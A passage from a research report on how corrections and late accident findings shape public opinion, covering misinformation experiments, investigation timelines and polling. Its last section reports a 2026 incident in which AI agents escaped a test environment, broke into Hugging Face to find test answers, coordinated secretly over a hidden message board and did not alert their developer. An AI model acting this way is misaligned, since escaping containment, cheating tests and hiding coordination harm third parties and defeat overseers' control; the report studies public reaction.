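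Students in the control group gave 1.3 such answers on average. Those who read the correction late gave 3.5, and those who read it immediately gave 4.0. The difference between the two correction groups was small enough to be chance. Forgetting does not explain the result, because everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction. Leaving out those who did not recall it did not change the pattern.

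The immediate group's result is more surprising because these students read about the explosions and toxic fumes only after learning that the closet was empty, and they still used the paint and gas to explain them. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people not only fail to revise old conclusions but also draw new ones from a discredited fact.

### Why another cause works better than a denial

The 1992 experiment could not show how much the correction helped, because every student who read about the paint also read the correction. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, ran two further experiments that added a group who did not read a correction.

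One of the experiments, with 61 students, tested whether the paint influenced people only because it was easy to remember, as the simple version of the availability heuristic would predict. Some students read that the paint and gas cylinders were for sale in a shop across the street. Of these students, 80% remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that blamed paint and gas. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave an average of 3.88, or 3.40 if they also read the correction. A detail therefore has to help explain the event to keep its influence, and being memorable is not enough.

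The other experiment split 81 students into four groups. Some read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which pointed to arson. The table gives the average number of answers per student.

| What the students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
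| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Closet empty from the start, evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The last group never read about paint in the closet, so its average of 2.10 answers is the baseline. Students who read the uncorrected story averaged 2.22 more. A bare denial removed only about 8% of that increase, while a denial with evidence of arson removed about 77%. Better memory for the correction cannot explain the difference, since 95% of the students who read the bare denial recalled it, compared with 75% of those who also read about arson.

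The likely explanation is that a denial removes one cause without supplying another. Envelopes and school supplies do not account for explosions and toxic fumes, so readers who need an answer return to the denied cause, the only explanation they have. Arson gives them a different way to explain the fire.

Students who read about both the paint and the arson mostly stopped using the paint or gas as the explanation, but they still mentioned them 3.25 times on average. That was almost as often as students who read no correction (3.47) and far more often than those who never read about the paint or gas (0.29).

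Readers who still cite the paint after a denial are also not plainly irrational. Thick, oily smoke and explosions are evidence for paint and gas, and a reader might reasonably wonder whether the police were right the first time or the second. When asked directly about the cause, only 13% of all the students in the shop experiment blamed the paint and gas, though about 65% mentioned them somewhere in their answers. Opinion polls nearly always ask direct questions, so they could miss the old cause's influence entirely.

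The finding that a correction works better when it supplies another cause is less secure than its fame suggests. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated the warehouse experiment online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. Among 78 people who typed their own answers, a correction with evidence of arson reduced mentions of the paint and gas, but it was unclear whether it worked better than a correction alone. Among 75 people who divided points among a list of possible answers, it probably did, since the results were about four times as likely if the evidence of arson helped as if it made no difference.

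In two larger experiments, with 157 and 166 people, Connor Desai and Reimers added a group who read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. This group blamed the paint about as often as people who had read both the original claim and the correction, even though they had never built an explanation around it. The gap that a correction leaves in a story therefore cannot be the whole reason people keep blaming the paint. Connor Desai and Reimers suggested that people search their memory for possible causes and remember the paint but not the context in which they read about it.

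### Two explanations and a new test

These results bear on two competing explanations compared in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, a review by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022). In one explanation, people store both the false claim and the correction in memory, but a question can bring back the familiar claim without the correction. This would explain why the effect is larger in older people, after repeated exposure to the claim, and as more time passes.

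The other explanation is that when people read a correction, they never fully work it into their mental model of the event, their connected account of what happened and why. Removing the old cause would leave that account incomplete, so they keep part of the old cause. Ecker and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary, and a detailed correction that gives another cause should help if either is right.

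In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) asked 435 people to read an invented report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish. One source blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals in the water, and another source then withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility. Half the participants learned who each source was before reading its statement, and the other half learned afterwards.

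All participants knew who the sources were before giving a final judgement, but half learned this only after reading the story. If corrections fail only at recall, the information should have influenced both halves. It influenced only the people who had it before they read. Among them, a credible accuser made the accusation stick more, and a credible source for the retraction made it stick less. Hey and colleagues also measured how participants understood the event partway through the story, and their understanding after the retraction strongly predicted their final judgement. This is good evidence that incomplete updating is at least part of the cause. The credibility of the retraction also influenced judgements in ways that the measure of understanding did not capture.

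This suggests that discrediting the first source on an accident may do little good once people have based their account on what that source said. The constable who spoke after the Spring crash had the credibility of his office that day. A reader who learned in 2023 that he had been too certain might not discount the other conclusions they had drawn from his statement. However, the waterworks experiment tested this over little more than an hour, and people may reconsider more thoroughly when the subject matters to them.

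### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of the false claim, but the remaining correlation was only −0.05, where zero would mean no remaining effect (*p* = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold).

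A correlation of that size equals a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. If someone picked at random one corrected reader and one person who had never heard the claim, the corrected reader would lean further towards it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the correction had worked perfectly. The Michigan experiments had only about 20 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a tenth of a standard deviation with the same probability would take about 1,570 people per group. Studies as small as the early ones usually miss modest effects, and the effects they do detect tend to look large. The average also probably combines detailed corrections that worked well with bare denials that did not.

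The average may overstate how well corrections work after accidents. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if the first source was credible, if people had heard the claim several times, or if time had passed before the correction. All three are common after a widely reported crash. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from whoever had made the false claim. In the Spring case, the constable made the false claim and the NTSB corrected it.

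*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), an earlier review, measured how far corrections change belief rather than how much influence is left over. It combined 65 results and found a moderate average effect, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.48 for false claims that researchers had invented and 0.14 for real ones. Squaring these figures shows that corrections accounted for about 23% of the variation in belief for invented claims and 2% for real ones. Part of that gap may exist because people had already heard the real claims many times, or because researchers tend to choose controversial ones. Either way, an invented story like the warehouse fire is easier to correct than a real claim.

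Researchers still disagree about the average effect of corrections on scientific topics. In December 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* published *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, a critique by Butler and colleagues of Chan and Albarracin's original analysis, and a reply by Chan and Albarracin (2025). The original analysis combined experiments on debunking, continued influence and several other kinds of correction. Participants do different tasks in these experiments, so the average depends partly on which ones researchers include.

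### Attitudes can outlast the belief

All these results concern what people believe about an event. Their feelings about whoever the story accused can respond differently to a correction. In three experiments reported in *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after it had been discredited, even when the correction came immediately. She called these lingering attitudes belief echoes and concluded that they can arise automatically or through deliberate thought. For example, a reader might associate a name with an unpleasant feeling before reaching the correction, or might accept that the accusation was false but still reason that a blameless person would not have attracted it.

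In the case of the Spring crash, a belief echo would mean that the first reports still made people uneasy about Autopilot after they had accepted the NTSB's account. Because people could have other reasons for unease, researchers would have to compare those who had believed the false report with similar people who had never heard it.

The lingering influence of a corrected claim could affect behaviour too. Ecker and colleagues cite evidence that such a claim can still influence how much people will pay for a product. This may be another reason American buyers stayed away from Audi after the government blamed the pedals.

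In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues found a similar gap between facts and attitudes during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first of two experiments, people read a news article about Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he described rising crime. Some versions added a fact-check with official figures showing that the 2015 homicide rate was half the 1991 rate. In two of those versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, dismissed the figures, and in one of them he also questioned the motives of the FBI, which had supplied them. The second experiment, run on the night of a presidential debate, tested a fact-check of Trump's claims about lost jobs in Michigan and Ohio.

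The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate in both experiments, even among Trump's supporters and after Manafort's objections. Neither Trump's nor Hillary Clinton's supporters changed their view of either candidate.

This result differs from a belief echo because Trump made the false claims himself, whereas in Thorson's experiments the false claims were about the person being judged. Someone who learned that Trump was wrong about crime and still liked him was not influenced by a discredited accusation. The nearest equivalent after an accident would be learning that a company had misdescribed a crash and trusting it as much as before. Attitudes to a new technology may also move more easily, because most people are less committed to driver-assistance software than voters are to a presidential candidate.

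Facts can fail to change people's attitudes because people interpret them differently. Nyhan and colleagues cite research showing that Democrats and Republicans updated their factual beliefs about the Iraq war fairly accurately over time but disagreed about what the facts meant. People could also accept the NTSB's report on Tempe but disagree about what it meant.

*Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes the evidence on withdrawn accusations against individuals as mixed, with some studies finding that they still affect people's impressions of the person and others finding that they do not. It suggests that an accusation may have a lasting effect only if it fits the other information people have. Ecker and colleagues note that there seems to be little lasting effect when the accused is not a disliked politician. If companies are similar, the lasting effect should be strongest among people who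 already disliked the company, and weak or absent among everyone else.

In three experiments on political figures, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler found that people punished a politician when positive information about him or her turned out to be false, so discredited praise can be worse than no praise. Cruise may be a parallel because its first account of its crash was misleadingly favourable, but national polls did not ask about the company, so they cannot show whether people punished it.

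### Whether corrections backfire

Corrections could even strengthen false beliefs, which researchers call the backfire effect. In its best-known form, people whose politics conflict with a correction end up believing the false claim more firmly. Nyhan and Reifler found this in two of five studies in 2010, but it then proved difficult to reproduce. Nyhan and colleagues report that Wood and Porter tested 52 issues and found no backfire on any of them, although people's politics affected how much their beliefs changed on about 80% of the issues. Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to run experiments during the 2016 campaign. Conditions favored backfire, but the beliefs of Trump's supporters still became more accurate.

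Ecker and colleagues describe a growing consensus that corrections usually help at least a little, even when they conflict with someone's worldview. People who dislike a correction typically change their beliefs less than others do, but in the same direction.

*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), an eye-tracking study using invented news stories, found evidence against the related worry that repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar and so more believable. A retracted cause still influenced readers, but explicitly reminding them of the original claim reduced its influence and helped them remember the true cause. An investigator can therefore safely write that early reports said nobody was driving, as long as the next sentence explains who was.

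In Connor Desai and Reimers' study, readers who saw only a correction then blamed the paint, which is a reason for some caution when correcting a story for people who never heard it. But Ecker and colleagues concluded that corrections do not generally increase false beliefs among such people. The findings may differ because of what was measured, since it is easier to name the paint as a possible cause of an explosion than to believe it was there.

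### From the laboratory to an accident report

Supplying another cause should also help in accident reports, because the advantage depends on how people make sense of events in general. The NTSB's reports on Spring and Tempe both named a human cause that readers could put in place of runaway software. NASA's study of Toyota's electronics and NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation mainly reported finding no fault, which resembles telling people that the closet was empty. People also have to find the new cause believable, and Audi 5000 owners could accept the government's explanation only if they accepted that they had made the mistake themselves.

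Experimental results on the timing of corrections are a poor guide to real accidents. Johnson and Seifert's late correction came a few pages after the false claim, whereas accident reports come months or years after the first news. Ecker and colleagues found that the benefits of a correction can last several weeks but sometimes wear off sooner. A poll taken a few months after an investigators' report could therefore show no change even if the report had convinced everyone who read about it. Experimenters also make sure that every participant sees the correction, which no agency can do.

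The vividness of an accident may matter less than one would expect. Ecker and colleagues describe research that compared two false accounts of a plane crash, one blaming a terrorist attack with many deaths and the other a technical fault with none. The more emotional account was no harder to correct. But reading a paragraph about deaths is mild compared with watching the Tempe video, and vivid accidents also get more coverage, which repeats the first account more often.

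Most of these experiments correct a false cause of a real event, but a later finding can also show that the event never happened. Correcting the story of the AI drone that "killed" its operator leaves nothing to explain. If people hold on to false causes because dropping them leaves a gap in their mental model, they should give up an invented event more easily than a wrong cause. They could still keep a belief echo, such as a vague sense that military AI has turned on its operators before.

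Readers find it easier to add a fact to a story than to remove one, so a finding that makes an incident look worse, such as a concealed defect, is easier to take in than one that clears the system. Slovic's asymmetry principle, which concerns trust, leads to the same prediction, but the difference in memory would exist even for readers who trusted everyone involved.

None of these experiments corrected a story about an AI failure, and researchers have seldom tested whether correcting one specific claim changes a person's broader views. A direct test could add the Michigan conditions to the simple Spring experiment. Everyone would read the constable's account. After that, one group would read nothing more, a second would read the NTSB's conclusion that Autopilot was not running, a third would also read that a drunk driver caused the crash, and a fourth would read only about the drunk driver.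 Interviewing everyone again after several months would show how long any change lasted. If the remaining influence were as small as Walter and Tukachinsky's average, the test would need about 6,300 people.

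## How much of a later investigation reaches the public?

Outside the laboratory, people hear about the investigators' report on an accident only if journalists cover it and the public is still paying attention. Most of these reports come out long after public interest has fallen sharply.

This limits how far a report can move opinion, however convincing it is. In the weeks after the Tempe crash, 60% of American adults had heard about it, and the share who thought self-driving cars less safe than human drivers rose by 14 points. Suppose investigators had then cleared the car completely, and everyone who heard this returned to their earlier view. If the rise was spread evenly among people who knew of the crash, and one in six of them heard about the report, the share would fall by 2.3 points. Two polls of 2,200 people each could not reliably detect that, because the margin of error on the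 difference is about three points. The report would have to reach more than a fifth of the people who knew of the crash for the fall to exceed that margin.

### How quickly attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs described the general pattern in 1972 and called it the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists care about a problem. Then something dramatic alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it until they realise what a solution would require. Interest declines, and the problem ends up with little attention, though more than it had before. Downs was writing about domestic issues such as the environment, where attention rises and falls over years. Critics have objected that he described too many stages and overlooked how attention to one issue can increase or reduce attention to another. He also gave no timetable, so the cycle alone can't show which stage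 the public would have reached when an accident report came out.

In *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016) used Wikipedia page views to measure how attention to aircraft accidents rises and falls. They followed the daily views of articles created within three days of an accident, about 200 in English and 80 in Spanish, for 50 days. In 73% of cases, views peaked less than five days after the article appeared. Views then fell steeply, by a roughly constant proportion each day, and this phase usually ended within three to ten days.

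The death toll did not affect the speed of the decline. It did affect the height of the peak, but in the English edition only for accidents that killed more than about 40 people. For the same death toll, an accident involving a North American airline drew about 50 times as many English-language views as one involving an African airline.

Page views measure what people look up, not what newspapers print, although Wikipedia traffic tracks Google searches closely. Page views also don't always decline smoothly. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that their model fitted badly when something new happened soon after the accident, such as the discovery of the plane's black box.

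News coverage seems to last somewhat longer. According to Brookings' *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2016), the opening chapter of a 2003 book by Roger Cobb and David Primo, most major stories last a few weeks. Coverage of a disaster moves from the damage and the victims to the cause, and then to what the government will do about it. The press covers a disaster more when the cause is mysterious, and for longer when the person to blame is prominent.

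Death tolls predict news coverage poorly. In the week of 14 July 1996, 842 people died on American roads, and none of those accidents made the national news. The explosion of TWA flight 800 off New York that week killed 230 people and became the year's biggest press story.

News about automated driving also comes in bursts. Five leading German newspapers and news sites ran 359 articles on the subject between May 2017 and October 2018, with no overall trend. The busier months included January 2018, when a Tesla hit a parked fire engine, and March 2018, the month of the Tempe and Mountain View crashes. In the 14 days after an accident, headlines were considerably more negative than at other times. The tone of the articles changed less, and the balance of arguments for and against the technology did not change, so people who read only the headlines would have got the worst impression.

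Forty-two percent of the articles did not indicate how automated the vehicle was. A reader who doesn't know whether a car had a supervisor or was only assisting its driver will struggle to see what an investigator's conclusion about it means for other cars. The count ended a year before the NTSB gave its probable cause for the Tempe crash, so it can't show how the German press treated that finding.

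Product launches can also cause bursts of news coverage. The European Commission's research service analysed 2,921 articles on autonomous vehicles from 2024 and 2025, and one of the main peaks came in October 2024, when Elon Musk announced Tesla's Cybercab (JRC, 2026). A late investigation report therefore competes for space with product launches as well as newer crashes.

Nuclear accidents stay in the news longer because the danger continues. Coverage of Three Mile Island eased on the second day, when officials thought the crisis had passed and some editors wondered whether they had overreacted. It surged on the third day, after the plant released more radiation and officials advised pregnant women and small children to leave.

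Friedman (2011), in *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, judged that the media covered radiation better at Fukushima than at the two earlier accidents. This was partly because newspapers could publish background articles and interactive graphics online, though television coverage still had problems. Friedman assessed the first months of coverage, before the Japanese parliament's commission had reported. Despite the better early explanations, many Japanese people still expected lasting harm from the radiation ten years later.

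### When the report arrives

US agencies publish their conclusions well after this period of attention ends. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives the agency's target time for completing an investigation, and GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2023) gives the actual averages. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) gives figures for a sample of NHTSA's defect investigations from 2018 and 2019.

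| Type of investigation | Target | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 2016 | 12 to 24 months | 18.7 months |
| NTSB, 2020 | 12 to 24 months | 21.6 months |
| NHTSA preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days |
| NHTSA engineering analysis | One year | 1,001 days |

The NTSB's average investigation time in 2020 was about 13 times the 50 days for which García-Gavilanes and colleagues tracked readers. Its investigators have to collect records and interviews, analyse them, draft a report and get it approved, sometimes at a public board meeting. The agency has about 400 staff, roughly as many as 20 years earlier.

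Preliminary reports come sooner than final ones. The NTSB published one 23 days after the Spring crash and one 67 days after the Tempe crash. Both would still have come after the first steep drop in attention, and neither gave a cause.

Some evidence now reaches the public before investigators report their findings. Columbia Journalism Review described how inexpensive antennas pick up air traffic conversations and aircraft positions, which anyone with a tablet can follow. People get real data while they are still interested, but this also encourages amateurs to guess at the cause, and a recording of a pilot's last words can't show what failed.

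A new accident can give people another chance to learn what investigators found about an old one. *Memory Remains* (2016), a study of Wikipedia traffic, looked at what happened after a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew his plane into the Alps in March 2015. Views of the article on American Airlines flight 587, which crashed in New York in 2001, rose the same day and stayed high for several days, although neither article linked to the other. The NTSB had long since published its conclusions about the older crash, so these readers could find the official cause, but page views don't show how many read that far.

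Scientific journals have the same problem when they retract flawed papers. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) cites evidence that most retractions appear after the public has lost interest in the paper. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) adds that a retraction sometimes draws new attention to the paper. Neither finding shows how many of the original readers learn of the retraction.

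### The drone that never attacked anyone

The correction to the story of an AI drone that "killed" its operator came quickly, within about a day of the first news reports. Colonel Hamilton told the story at a London conference held on 23 and 24 May 2023. The host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published a long summary on 26 May with three paragraphs on his talk. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI...*, few people noticed until 31 May, when social media users began posting screenshots, many of which left out that the event was supposed to be a simulation.

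News outlets picked up Hamilton's account on 1 June. Channel 4's fact-check *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which takes its title from Vice's headline, found that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. On 2 June the society added its notice that Hamilton had misspoken. Vice rewrote its headline to match, as Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) documented.

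Screenshots of the old headline kept circulating. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found Instagram users sharing the story as fact after the correction. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, dated one such post, a commentator's video, to the day of the correction.

The only count of the story's overall spread comes from *Can you Spot fake AI news?* (2023), a marketing study by the security software company Netskope. It found 1,689 pieces of coverage and 162,438 social media engagements, and estimated 1.33 million views. The story got more coverage than any of the other 14 false stories in the ranking, including the fake images of Donald Trump's arrest (671 pieces). But Netskope did not separate articles that repeated the claim from articles that corrected it, and it listed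 the story under a headline that reports the correction. It also put the delay before the correction at 13 days, counting from the society's summary to 8 June, although the society had corrected the story on 2 June.

Sandboxx concluded that most people ignored the correction, but gave no figures. That may be true of people on social media, but it is less clear for those who read the news articles because, according to Channel 4, many outlets included the Air Force's denial in their first reports. A proper comparison would require knowing how many people saw only the claim, how many saw only the correction, and how many saw both.

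In his correction, Hamilton withdrew the claim that anyone had run the simulation, but he still called the outcome plausible. People who had shared the story as a warning could therefore accept the correction and keep making the same argument.

### Whether clearing a system gets less coverage

A report that clears a product can make news, although people often assume that the press gives more space to damning ones. On the day the US government published its engineers' study of Toyota cars, MPR News' *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011) reported the finding in its headline and quoted the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, saying the cars were safe to drive. But Congress had asked for that study after televised hearings, and most reports that clear a product concern much less famous accusations.

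A simple count of articles would probably support the common belief that the press gives damning findings more space than exonerations, but it could mislead. Damning findings lead to recalls, lawsuits and resignations, which journalists also cover, while an exoneration usually leads to nothing more. Over a year, the damning report would get more coverage even if editors had given both reports the same space on the day of release. A fair test would count the first few days separately and match the reports by death toll, time since the accident and how well known the original accusation was.

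A gap might still exist because of the features that Cobb and Primo associate with long coverage. A report that blames a company gives journalists a prominent culprit they can still question. If the cause was a drunk driver who died in the crash, as at Spring, the mystery is solved and there is nobody to pursue. Editors may therefore favour damning reports even if they have no preference about the technology.

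The Boeing 737 MAX case had all of these features. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described this software in the pilots' manual.

The second crash came only 19 weeks after the first and revived interest in it while investigators were still working. Regulators then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States, and each new finding could affect when it would carry passengers again. *The Seattle Times* won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on the design flaws and on how regulators had let Boeing do much of its own safety assessment. In January 2020 Boeing released internal messages in which employees mocked the plane and its regulators. The US Congress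 tightened the rules for certifying aircraft in December 2020, and the next month Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

Another crash, a long grounding and a trove of embarrassing messages are each rare, but this case had all three, so we can't tell from it which one kept the findings in the news. Most accident reports come out with none of them.

### Decisions taken before the cause is known

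The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for an event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Such events are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or could do so, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Brookings quotes Birkland's point that everyday events seldom push a problem onto the agenda because people are used to them. Groups that already wanted a change in the law use a focusing event to argue for it. Attention may last only weeks, so they have to hurry, and politicians often act while investigators are still collecting evidence. Lawmakers who proposed bills after the Hugging Face incident faced the same time pressure.

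After TWA flight 800 exploded in 1996, the US government responded much faster to the suspected cause than to the actual one. Investigators at first suspected a bomb or a missile. In a CBS News poll taken days after the explosion and cited by Brookings, 83% of regular fliers wanted more spending on airline safety even if fares rose. President Clinton ordered tighter airport security within eight days, and that autumn Congress approved money for equipment to detect explosives. In August 2000, the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. US regulators did not require airlines to make such tanks less flammable until 2008, 12 years after the explosion.

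Germany's parliament voted to give up nuclear power 111 days after the Fukushima accident. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors, reversing much of a phase-out passed in 2002. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension, and the seven oldest reactors soon shut down. In May Germany's reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. Two weeks later an ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Parliament approved the phase-out on 30 June by 513 votes to 79.

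The Japanese parliament's commission did not call the Fukushima accident man-made until July 2012. It is hard to say whether an earlier finding would have changed the German vote. Merkel had argued that if such an accident could happen in a country as technically advanced as Japan, Germany had underestimated the risk. A German supporter of nuclear power could have replied that lax Japanese regulators were to blame, and an opponent could have answered that regulators can fail anywhere.

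The accident restored and sped up an exit from nuclear power that many Germans already wanted, and Merkel's party faced an important regional election that March.

German opinion later turned against the nuclear exit, but the government went ahead with it after postponing the final closures by three and a half months. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the exit was wrong and 34% thought it was right. The rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine probably explains the shift better than anything investigators had learned about Fukushima.

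Attention does not always produce a law. According to the US Department of Transportation, Congress held hearings on Toyota's runaway cars in February 2010, and its members asked for the study of the electronics. Lawmakers also drafted a Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which would have required data recorders and a system that lets the brake override the accelerator, and raised penalties for carmakers. Committees in both chambers approved versions of it, but neither chamber held a final vote before the session ended, so the bill had lapsed by the time the engineers reported in February 2011. A transport law passed in 2012 raised the penalties but left out the brake requirement.

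## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 do to public opinion?

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of whether opinion follows later findings. Investigators published their main conclusions 41 days after the public first heard of the attack, far sooner than the NTSB usually names a probable cause. Those conclusions made the incident look worse, and they mostly added to what people had already heard rather than correcting it. If opinion follows findings, worry about AI should have risen in July and again after the late August reports.

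Two national polls that asked Americans the same question before and after the incident found no such rise. Focus groups reacted strongly when they heard the story as part of a test message, but most participants had not heard of it before. Concern may have grown in September, but by then the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and the midterm campaigns were under way.

### How the account changed

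On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). Nobody had yet said publicly whose agent it was, so readers could easily have pictured a criminal using AI.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

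The next day, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the incident would finally lead to regulation. In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people expect or hope will change minds about larger risks. Few details were available at that point. Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

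On 28 July, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the models had also used accounts on a few other services. At the Black Hat security conference in August, the company disclosed that its agents had been exchanging messages through an improvised message board.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its full report, and METR, which tests what AI models can do, published another with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) summarised the outside findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Basu (2026) reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many generated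 reasoning that described hacking a real company as outside their assignment, but most of those continued anyway. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not known about the board or understood its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI found evidence that its training had rewarded some of the same kinds of behaviour, and it now used the term "warning shot" itself.

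These findings changed how bad the incident looked and who seemed to be to blame. In July it looked like a test that had escaped its limits. By the end of August it also looked like a two-month failure of training, monitoring and staff judgement. Slovic's work on risk suggests that its signal value should have increased, because agents that coordinate without permission are evidence about other systems of the same type.

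Some facts were less alarming. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data, and the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. The account may change again. Basu noted that the outside team had six days, examined only a small part of the episode, and relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes.

### The same question before and after

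In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, the figure was 53%, with 34% expecting more good than harm. Quinnipiac described this as "little changed". If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two, so a large increase in worry is unlikely.

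YouGov's two polls were closer together. From 29 May to 1 June, 65% of American adult citizens told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, in a sample of 1,604 (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). From 25 to 27 July, only days after OpenAI's announcement, YouGov (2026) questioned another 1,559 people, and 63% gave that answer. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.7 points, so the data are compatible with a rise of up to about three points, but not with anything like the 14-point change that Morning Consult measured after the Tempe crash.

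The totals could still hide opposite shifts among partisan groups. Between the two YouGov polls, the share answering "too quickly" rose from 59% to 65% among independents, but fell from 71% to 68% among Democrats and from 66% to 56% among Republicans. With roughly 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a change of about eight points. Only the Republican fall is larger, and it goes in the opposite direction from what the incident should have caused. It is also weak evidence, because it is only slightly beyond the margin and is one of three comparisons.

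Other pollsters also asked about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures from February, and YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) report the results when the polling centre AP-NORC asked in September. The last column of the table leaves out people who were unsure or did not answer.

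| Survey dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Only the two YouGov polls on either side of the Hugging Face incident, which seem to have used the same wording, are a fair comparison. YouGov's figure had already fallen six points between early May and the start of June, before anything comparable to the incident had happened, probably because the question changed. The early May poll shows nobody as unsure, while the next shows about 12%, and among people with an opinion the share rose slightly. Comparing May's 71% with July's 63% would therefore suggest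 that the incident had reassured people, and comparing Pew's 63% with AP-NORC's 64% would suggest that opinion had not changed all year.

Another baseline, Pew's June finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, has no later reading to compare it with. If Pew repeats the question, any change could reflect the incident or anything else that happened in between.

### Two surveys that were under way

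Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August. During that time, Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI accepted responsibility. The Rutgers report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, gives results for the whole period. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, almost the same as in late 2024. Half of respondents said they were worried, and the share who were angry had risen from 19% to 30%.

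Those figures can't show how the incident affected opinion, but the individual answers might. If people responded at an even rate, about 2,900 answered before 21 July and about 2,200 on or after it. The smallest change that comparing the two groups could detect is about three points, or slightly more after weighting. As is usual when an event interrupts a survey, the groups might also differ for other reasons. Rutgers filled quotas, so people from hard-to-recruit groups probably answered later.

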